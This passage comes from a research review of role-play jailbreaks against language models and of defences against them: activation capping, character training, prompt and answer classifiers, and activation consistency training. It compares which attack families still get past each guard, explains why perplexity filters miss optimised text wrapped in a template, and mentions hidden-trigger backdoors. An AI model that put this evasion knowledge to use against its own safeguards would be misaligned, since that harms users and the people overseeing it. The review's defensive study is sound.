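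Suppressing a character may also fail to restore refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a role-play attack on a model that isn't a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all chatbots. Removing the direction that the role-play text added to the model's activations still left 79.5% of attacks successful, and also strengthening refusal reduced that to 17.5%. These numbers may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the character direction points partly away from refusal in the non-transformer models but not in the transformers. They are still a reason to measure whether a model plays the character separately from whether it gives harmful answers.

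Lu and colleagues didn't measure how many characters a capped model can play. Researchers could measure this by running the original 275 roles with capping on, counting the full portrayals, and comparing the spread of the role vectors.

Effective dimension, which I recommended earlier for comparing models, would be misleading here if researchers used it alone. In the earlier example, the model had an effective dimension of about 1.9, and resemblance to the Assistant accounted for 70% of the variance. If capping shrank that component until it matched each of the other three, the total variance would fall by 60%, but the effective dimension would rise to 4. The characters would look more diverse by this measure even though they had moved closer together. A fair test would also report the total variance, measured at one of the capped layers.

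### Other languages, longer sessions and reasoning models

Lu and colleagues calibrated capping in English. Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. Two English axes from independent runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969. The other languages' axes had similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text online tended to have lower similarity.

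The model's average default state was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. An English cap would therefore push the model even on ordinary questions in Swahili, much like the constant steering that capping was meant to replace. Yoo and colleagues didn't test how capping affects jailbreaks or benchmarks in these languages, so the extent of the harm is unknown. When steering was strong enough, the English axis worked about as well as a language's own axis, so the floor may be a bigger problem than the direction.

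In the same study, Qwen fully played the assigned role in 82% of responses in languages with plenty of online text, but in only 38% of responses in languages with the least. Earlier work that Yoo and colleagues cite found that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with little online text. The model therefore seems to play characters less reliably in the languages where it is easier to jailbreak, the opposite of what we would expect if a wider range of characters made jailbreaking easier. I wouldn't read much into this incidental evidence, because poor language skills could weaken both role-play and refusal, and nobody checked the translations by hand.

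Models can also drift from the Assistant without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models did drift during much longer coding sessions. They copied a real session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and asked each copy questions such as which programming language it preferred. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how much each answer sounded like the default assistant. In 17 of 23 models from ten organisations, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless filler text of the same length.

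The two findings may not conflict, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while Ding and colleagues scored manner. Ding and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and a model that becomes less reserved, for example by saying it likes Python, hasn't become dangerous. They found that one short exchange, with a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the expected style, restored the default manner in nearly all the models they tried it on. Control exchanges suggested that the exchange reset style in general, so the reminder of identity may not have mattered much.

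Reasoning models are a bigger gap in the evidence. Lu and colleagues ran all their tests without reasoning, and a limited search found no test of activation capping on a reasoning model. The mathematics benchmark doesn't show whether capping is harmless for reasoning models, because they may write thousands of tokens before answering and the cap would act on each one. A reasoning model might also need to reason about what a villain would do to recognise a dangerous request, and nobody knows whether a cap would interfere with that.

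Li and colleagues found that steering the activations of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, towards assigned characters sharply increased its unsafe answers, though this doesn't establish that steering towards the Assistant would reduce them. Training on activations can also reduce attack success, even when it isn't described as tying the model to a character. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that one such method cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreak templates on Qwen3 8B from 62.6% to zero.

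Capping also works only if whoever runs the model keeps the cap on. A company can do that on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the cap.

### Training a different default character

Training a character into a model's weights requires no extra step while the model runs. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters were versions of the Assistant with strong personalities, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and over-apologetic ones, and one that deliberately gives subtly harmful advice.

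For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the smaller model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, this partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those as well.

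To find out how deeply the character had changed, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which. They then ranked about 150 traits by how often the model seemed to choose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character, so quite different models had come to prefer similar traits.

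They then compared the training with two ways of assigning a character that take less compute, system prompts and steering. Each model answered 500 prompts, each ending with one of eight instructions to stop role-playing and respond as its real self. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Its accuracy would be low if the model went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

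The characters assigned by system prompts broke down most easily. The steered characters held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average, and the second stage of training helped.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. After the first stage of training alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

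The trained models' answers were also more coherent than the steered models' in 78% to 94% of paired comparisons, as judged by another model. Steering had made some answers so exaggerated that they stopped making sense.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except in the malicious character. That seems mostly right, but Qwen's score fell on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It dropped from 54.7% to 47.9% after training on a character devoted to human flourishing, and to 47.4% after training on the loving character. Both characters gained more than ten points on a test of common-sense reasoning. Training a pleasant character can apparently change a model in ways largely unrelated to its personality.

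### Staying in character is a different outcome from refusing harm

These experiments didn't test whether a trained character resists role-play jailbreaks. The classifier test used instructions to drop a character and didn't offer the model another one. In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to take on a character who will comply. A model trained to be loving might ignore an instruction to be its real self and still agree to play a villain in a story.

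The classifier also recognises only manner, so a malicious character that keeps giving bad advice after an instruction to stop role-playing gets the highest score for staying in character. The table separates the two outcomes, with examples from Maiya and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues.

| | Avoids harmful help | Gives harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its default character | Sarcastic Llama, asked where to buy steroids, jokes and suggests legal supplements | Malicious Llama gives misleading advice, as trained |
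| Takes on another character | Capped Qwen plays the broker but refuses or redirects | Uncapped Qwen plays the broker and complies |

Testing whether the trained characters resist attacks would be fairly easy, because Maiya and colleagues released their models. Researchers could run the same role-play jailbreaks on the original Llama, the loving version and the sarcastic version, and score each response for which character is speaking and how harmful it is. The loving version might not do best, because Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on a character made models refuse less often even when the character was harmless. Maiya and colleagues' training could have the same side effect.

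Maiya and colleagues also didn't check whether training a model to have a new default character reduces the number of other characters it can play. So far, researchers have mostly tried changing the default character, which is a separate intervention from removing the others.

### What a narrower range would cost

Holding a model close to the Assistant character can also protect users who aren't trying to jailbreak it. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, capping stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and stopped Llama from supporting a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. The drawbacks are harder to judge because the published tests mostly don't measure them.

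A cap would probably harm fiction most. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, requests to write in a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the Assistant, so a cap would intervene in the kind of writing where a distinctive voice matters. The jailbreak test counted it as a success when the steered Llama turned an extremist's call for sabotage into a list of boycotts, but the same change would be a failure for a novelist writing that extremist's speech.

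Capping may harm story writing more than role-play. In Danilov and colleagues' comparison, the Assistant shared 44 prominent features with role-play at the middle layer, but only seven with story writing. Steering with four features from an earlier layer made the model comment, as the Assistant, on how it would play the part or write the story instead of doing so. Steering with single features is much cruder than capping, so a capped model might still write good fiction, but none of the four benchmarks would show whether it can.

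Simulation has a similar problem, because researchers use models to play survey respondents, patients or people in an argument, and those characters are useful only if they differ from the Assistant. Assigned characters already fade as conversations get longer, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that training models to give agreeable answers may make this worse for characters who behave in socially unexpected ways. Holding a model more firmly to the Assistant would presumably make other characters even harder to maintain, though someone running a simulation on their own computer could choose not to do this.

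Capping might also make models refuse too many harmless requests. The four benchmarks contain ordinary tasks, not innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, reversing the effect of a role-play scenario also made Gemma refuse far more benign requests. A capped model tends to redirect, so it could answer a harmless question with bland, over-cautious advice, which wouldn't be counted as a refusal. To catch this, researchers would need to ask people whether the answers were still useful.

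The remaining risk is that the fixed character is itself flawed. Lu and colleagues distinguish building a good character from keeping the model in it, and capping does only the second. If the Assistant has a bad habit, capping may preserve it.

Yoo and colleagues report that Qwen's Assistant Axis in Chinese had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, lower than for any other language with plenty of online text. They suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include an element of rule-following, citing work in which Qwen models refuse to answer or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese despite knowing the facts. This interpretation of the axis is speculative, but if it is right, steering Qwen towards its Chinese Assistant could make it less honest on those topics while making it safer against jailbreaks.

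A flaw in the default character can also be hard to find. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to have an evil character. Jailbreaks that matched that character strongly activated the model's internal direction for evil, while direct malicious requests failed and left the activation near its normal level. In versions with a hidden trigger, the jailbreaks had this effect only when the trigger was present. A developer who tested such a model only with direct requests could easily conclude that its character was sound, and then hold the model to that character more firmly.

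## When role-play attacks are blocked, do other techniques still work?

Role-play is only one attack family, meaning a group of jailbreaks that rely on the same weakness. Others include many-shot prompting, optimised text and requests disguised as a different task. These may all still work even if a developer holds the model firmly to a good default character.

The objection that attackers will switch to another technique combines two claims: that other techniques still work on the model, and that real attackers turn to them once role-play stops working. Researchers can test the first claim in a laboratory. The second depends on attackers' skill and patience, and researchers can settle it only with records of real attacks over time.

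### What blocking one family is worth

Suppose role-play attacks succeed on 70% of harmful requests, a second family of attacks on 40% and a third on 30%, and each family's success is independent of the others'. All three would fail on 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 12.6% of requests, so an attacker who tried all three would get a harmful answer to about 87% of requests.

Suppose a defence cuts role-play's success rate by 60%, about as much as Lu and colleagues report for activation capping, so that it falls to 28%. All three families then fail on 0.72 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 30.2% of requests, so an attacker who tries all three still succeeds on about 70%. An attacker who uses only the best family would switch to the second-best, and their success rate would fall from 70% to 40%.

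The successes are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the technique. The table shows how much this affects the percentage of requests on which at least one family succeeds.

| Overlap between families | No defence | Role-play cut to 28% | Role-play stopped entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: the same requests are easy for every family | 70 | 40 | 40 |
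| None beyond chance (independent) | 87 | 70 | 58 |
| As little as possible | 100 | 98 | 70 |

With complete overlap, the defence lowers the attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points, and stopping role-play entirely would lower it no further. With as little overlap as possible, the same defence lowers it by only two points. Real models probably fall between the first two rows. To find out where, researchers would have to publish which requests each attack succeeded on, as well as its overall success rate.

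### Which families still work

Something like this experiment has already happened for one narrow kind of role-play. In the jailbreaks that spread online in 2023, the user pasted in a ready-made character, such as the amoral adviser AIM. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested three of these jailbreaks and 16 other attacks on six models, using 100 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt within a fixed limit got a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the best attack in each family succeeded against the two strongest models.

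| Attack family | Attempts allowed | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ready-made character | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Instructions about the style of the answer | 5 | 38 | 8 |
| Optimised text | 15 | 16 | 44 |
| Request disguised as another task | 36 | 98 | 60 |
| Request reworded by another model | 80 | 87 | 17 |

The ready-made characters succeeded less often than plain requests, but other families of attack still worked. Luo and Han think the characters did poorly because developers have trained newer models to resist them. This seems likely, since the same three prompts succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on Vicuna, an older open model.

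The gap isn't due to the families' very different numbers of attempts. The style instructions reached 38% on GPT-4o with the same five attempts as the characters. The best disguise attack, SequentialBreak, hides the request in a series of other tasks. One round takes only three attempts, and an average round succeeded on 82% of requests on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude Sonnet 4.

These results don't show that role-play in general has stopped working. A character written for a specific request, as in persona modulation, may get past a model that has learned to recognise three famous prompts. The families also overlap, since two of the three SequentialBreak templates set the request inside a game. Some of what counts as disguise here may therefore work the same way as the fictional scenes in role-play attacks.

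The most effective family of attacks also changes from model to model. Luo and Han later ran five of the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, using a different set of 200 requests. SequentialBreak succeeded on only 7.5% of them. An attack that combines a fixed template with optimised text succeeded on 74%, up from 9% on GPT-4o. The different requests may explain part of this change, but hardly all of it. Developers therefore can't assume that the next model will have the same main weakness as the last one.

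### Filters miss different families

Some safeguards don't depend on the model's character. An input guard is a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output guard reads the model's answer, usually together with the prompt. In principle, an output guard should complement character-based defences well, because instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous whichever character the model is playing.

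Luo and Han tested both kinds of guard against the five attacks they judged most representative. These are the success rates on GPT-3.5, in percent. The first two attacks use optimised text, and the fourth is SequentialBreak.

| Defence | Template with optimised text | Optimised text alone | Style instructions | Disguised request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
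| Input: perplexity filter | 100 | 2 | 92 | 100 | 96 |
| Input: Prompt Guard 2 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 59 | 96 |
| Input: WildGuard | 0 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 72 |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 96 | 3 | 69 | 98 | 94 |
| Output: Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 17 | 3 | 97 | 41 |
| Output: WildGuard | 12 | 20 | 6 | 60 | 35 |
| Output: both of these | 3 | 11 | 2 | 55 | 9 |

Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, completely stopped two of the attacks and cut success by 54% on average across all five attacks and two models. But the reworded requests got through as often as before, so an attacker free to choose the technique would succeed almost as often as without the classifier. An average reduction across attacks can therefore make a defence look much better than it is, and the highest remaining success rate is more informative.

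The perplexity filter shows why a defence can stop one family and miss the rest. Perplexity measures how surprising a text of T tokens is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

Optimised text is often gibberish, so its perplexity is high. Reworded and disguised requests are ordinary prose or code, so their perplexity is too low to trigger the filter. The filter also missed optimised text inside a template, probably because perplexity is the exponential of an average over all the tokens, and the template's ordinary tokens lower that average. Suppose each ordinary token adds 2 to the sum being averaged and each odd one adds 10. With 20 ordinary tokens and 20 odd ones, the average is 6 and the perplexity is about 400. With 480 ordinary tokens and the same 20 odd ones, the average is 2.32 and the perplexity is about 10.

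Of the defences in this table, the reminder comes closest to strengthening the Assistant character, since it adds text to the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. On GPT-3.5, it nearly eliminated one of the attacks but hardly affected disguised or reworded requests. It was weaker on Vicuna, where that attack still succeeded 59% of the time.

Output guards worked well against every attack except SequentialBreak, which still succeeded on about half the requests when Luo and Han combined four guards. This may be because the harmful part of the answer is hard to spot among the other tasks.

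Combining guards that read prompts with guards that read answers worked much better, because each caught some of what the other missed. Two input guards and two output guards together left SequentialBreak with a 16% success rate on GPT-3.5 and no other attack above 4%. Adding a reminder and a third output guard brought the highest rate down to 7%. (Differences of a few points in these results mean little. In one case, adding output guards appears to raise an attack's success from zero to 3%, which should be impossible when the input guards had already blocked every prompt.)

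The full combination lowered the quality score of answers to ordinary requests by about 9% and added two seconds to the average reply. On GPT-5.4-mini it stopped all five attacks, but it also raised the rejection rate from zero to 7.6% on 250 harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous.

These tests are limited as evidence about role-play for two reasons. Luo and Han left the ready-made characters out of the defence tests because those characters had already failed on the newer models, so we don't know how well the guards catch an answer given in character. The researchers also fixed the attacks in advance, choosing them for their success on undefended models, so none was designed to get past these guards.

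An output guard also can't undo what a model has already done. Developers increasingly use models as agents, which plan, store notes and operate software over many steps. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on an agent built on two small open models. They found that plans, memory and tool use could still be unsafe even when a defence had filtered the final response, so an attack success rate based on final answers wouldn't count these failures.

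### Trying the same attack again

An attacker whose first attempt fails can also just repeat it, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If one attempt has probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

But p varies between requests, which changes the result for a whole set of requests. Luo and Han repeated their harmful requests up to 80 times without a jailbreak. The table compares the measured success rates with what the formula would give if p were the same for every request and equal to the average success rate for a single attempt.

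| Attempts per request | Vicuna, measured (%) | Vicuna, same p for all (%) | GPT-4o, measured (%) | GPT-4o, same p for all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 58 | 86 | 7 | 21 |
| 15 | 83 | over 99 | 7 | 51 |
| 36 | 94 | over 99 | 8 | 82 |
| 80 | 98 | over 99 | 11 | 98 |

Success rose much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally easy, because the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts and mostly hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* describes this averaging effect, in which the failure rate for each request falls exponentially with repeated attempts but the average across requests falls only as a power law.

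A simple case shows how. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

One attempt fails on half the requests, nine attempts on a tenth and 99 attempts on a hundredth. If every request had p = 0.5 instead, nine attempts would fail on only 0.2% of them. More generally, if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls roughly as k^(−b). The more requests there are that almost never succeed, the smaller b is, and the less the attacker gains from persistence. (The power law for many-shot prompting describes something else, the effect of adding examples to a single prompt.)

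On GPT-4o, eighty plain attempts succeeded on only 11% of requests, while three attempts with SequentialBreak succeeded on 82%. An attacker facing a similar model would gain far more from changing technique than from trying again. On Vicuna, however, repeating the plain request was almost enough.

Success rates are comparable only when attackers had the same number of attempts. A defence that halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds may do very little against someone who can try 100 times. Companies that run their own models can limit repeated attempts, for example by applying stricter filters to accounts that keep breaking the rules, but people who download an open model face no such limit.

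### Training that carries over to other families

If defences only ever worked on the attacks they were built for, blocking one family would always leave the rest open. Some defences do better than this. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, describe a method that leaves a model's weights alone and adjusts the strength of about a fifth of its attention heads. For each of these heads, a small learned function looks at what the head is searching for at the current token and multiplies the head's output by

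α = exp[ λ tanh( q · w / √d + b ) ]

Here q is the head's query, a list of d numbers that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The parameters w and b are learned, and λ is log 5, so α always lies between one fifth and five. The adjustment applies only while the model reads the prompt. Training selects the heads and learns the functions together, so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones as before.

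In one experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained separate versions, each on 15 harmful examples of a single type and 15 harmless examples. They then tested every version on that type and eight others it had not seen in training. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts rejected, averaged over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Higher is better.

| Test prompts | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on hand-written jailbreaks | Trained on one kind of optimised text |
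|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90.4 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| Requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 48.9 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 92.3 |
| Optimised text (six methods) | 74.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 98.3 |

Training on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, made the models reject most jailbreaks as well. They rejected 10.3% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, slightly more than the 8.6% rejected without the defence. They still gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary requests.

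Training on hand-written jailbreaks, which often rely on role-play, also raised rejection of optimised text from 74% to 98%. This is the best evidence here that a defence against one family of attacks doesn't have to push attackers to another. The different families may depend partly on the same weakness, such as the faint sign of harm that Chowdhury and colleagues found at the start of the answer. If so, a defence that strengthens refusal itself would work against all of them, but one that only keeps the model in character would not.

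The result is less broad than the nine types of prompt suggest. Six of the nine use optimised text, and many of those attacks were weak to begin with, since Llama 3.1 8B rejected 92% of them with no defence. Obidov and colleagues also didn't score role-play separately from other hand-written jailbreaks or test many-shot prompting.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can't show how a defence holds up once attackers know about it. An adaptive attack is designed or trained against a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences against jailbreaks.

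Obidov and colleagues repeated two of their attacks, this time aiming them at the defended models. The average rejection rate for text optimised with the GCG method fell from 95.6% in the fixed test to 88.9%. For reworded requests it fell from 93.8% to 81.5%, so about three times as many got through.

Some models kept little of the protection. The defended Llama 3.1 8B rejected 98.3% of the reworded requests in the fixed test but only 78.3% once the attack could adapt to its refusals. With no defence, it rejected 71.5%.

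*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* reports a more durable defence for reasoning models. It starts from pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The two share only about six tokens, the template tokens just before the model begins its reasoning. Activation consistency training makes the model's activations at those tokens match, by minimising

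loss = Σ ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)‖²

over every layer and every shared token, where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original. A similar term for harmless requests keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. If the match is good, the model starts its answer to a jailbreak in nearly the same state as if the user had asked plainly, and it refuses. This is also roughly where Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the sign of harm.

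The researchers compared this with output training, which teaches the model to give the jailbreak the same written reply that the original model gave to the plain request. They trained each model on about 100 pairs, then tested it on fixed jailbreaks and against a second model they had trained by reinforcement learning to attack it specifically. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: activation training | Fixed: output training | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: activation training | Adaptive: output training |
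|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15.3 |

The fixed and adaptive columns are not directly comparable, because the adaptive attacker had 40 attempts at each request and needed only one success. It is fairer to compare the two defences against the same attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training did slightly better than activation training in the fixed test but much worse against the adaptive attacker, so a developer who ran only the fixed test would have picked the weaker defence.

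Activation training also worked against an attack on the model's reasoning. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that ended in a decision to comply, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while output-trained models often complied.

The zeros in the table may partly reflect a limited attacker. The trained attacker succeeded on 36% of requests against Qwen3-1.7B with output training, with 40 attempts per request, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51%. So the attacker must have missed approaches that work, and a stronger attacker might also find some that work against activation training.

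More importantly for whether other techniques still work, the adaptive attacker learned from the same kind of reworded request that the defence trained on. The test therefore shows that the defence can withstand new attacks of roughly the same kind. It doesn't show how well the defence would work against optimised text, and the researchers warn that an attacker with access to the model's weights might get past it.

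The same method did much worse in another test, where researchers used it to train models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the model is asked to process. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time, while a trained attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59.3% of examples. Even allowing for the extra attempts, the fixed test made the defense look much stronger than it was.

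The jailbreak defence also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop.

Most of the models in these experiments are small. When Luo and Han ran trials on the leading commercial models, success rates were close to zero, which they attribute to the providers' extensive internal safeguards. Published single-message attacks therefore seem to rarely work against the best-protected systems when used unchanged. The trials provide less evidence about attackers who adapt to those safeguards or spread a request over several messages.

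### Would attackers really switch?

All of this evidence concerns the first claim, that other techniques still work, and is little evidence of how often people would use them. Mia and colleagues' catalogue of 116 distinct jailbreak attacks shows what is possible, but it covers research and doesn't show what attackers do.

Some jailbreak techniques take much more effort than others. Anyone can write a role-play prompt in plain English or copy one from a website. Optimised text usually requires an open model, suitable hardware and some programming, unless someone else publishes text that works. Many-shot prompting needs a long list of harmful examples. A casual user who can't get an answer through role-play may well give up, but a determined attacker would probably try another technique. Blocking role-play could therefore prevent a large share of misuse, but little of the most dangerous misuse.

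To find out whether attackers switch techniques or give up, a company could sort the jailbreak attempts in its records by type and compare the months before and after it introduces a defence against role-play. If attackers switch, the same accounts should make fewer role-play attempts and more attempts of other kinds. If they give up, their total number of attempts should fall. Introducing the defence for some users before others would help to separate its effect from changes in which techniques are popular or news about a new one.

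Such records would still be incomplete. A company only counts the attempts it detects, so if attackers switched to a technique that its classifiers miss, they would appear to have given up. Blocked users may also open new accounts or go to another company's model. Public collections of jailbreak prompts avoid some of these problems, but they only contain what people choose to share, and attackers have good reason to keep a working method private.
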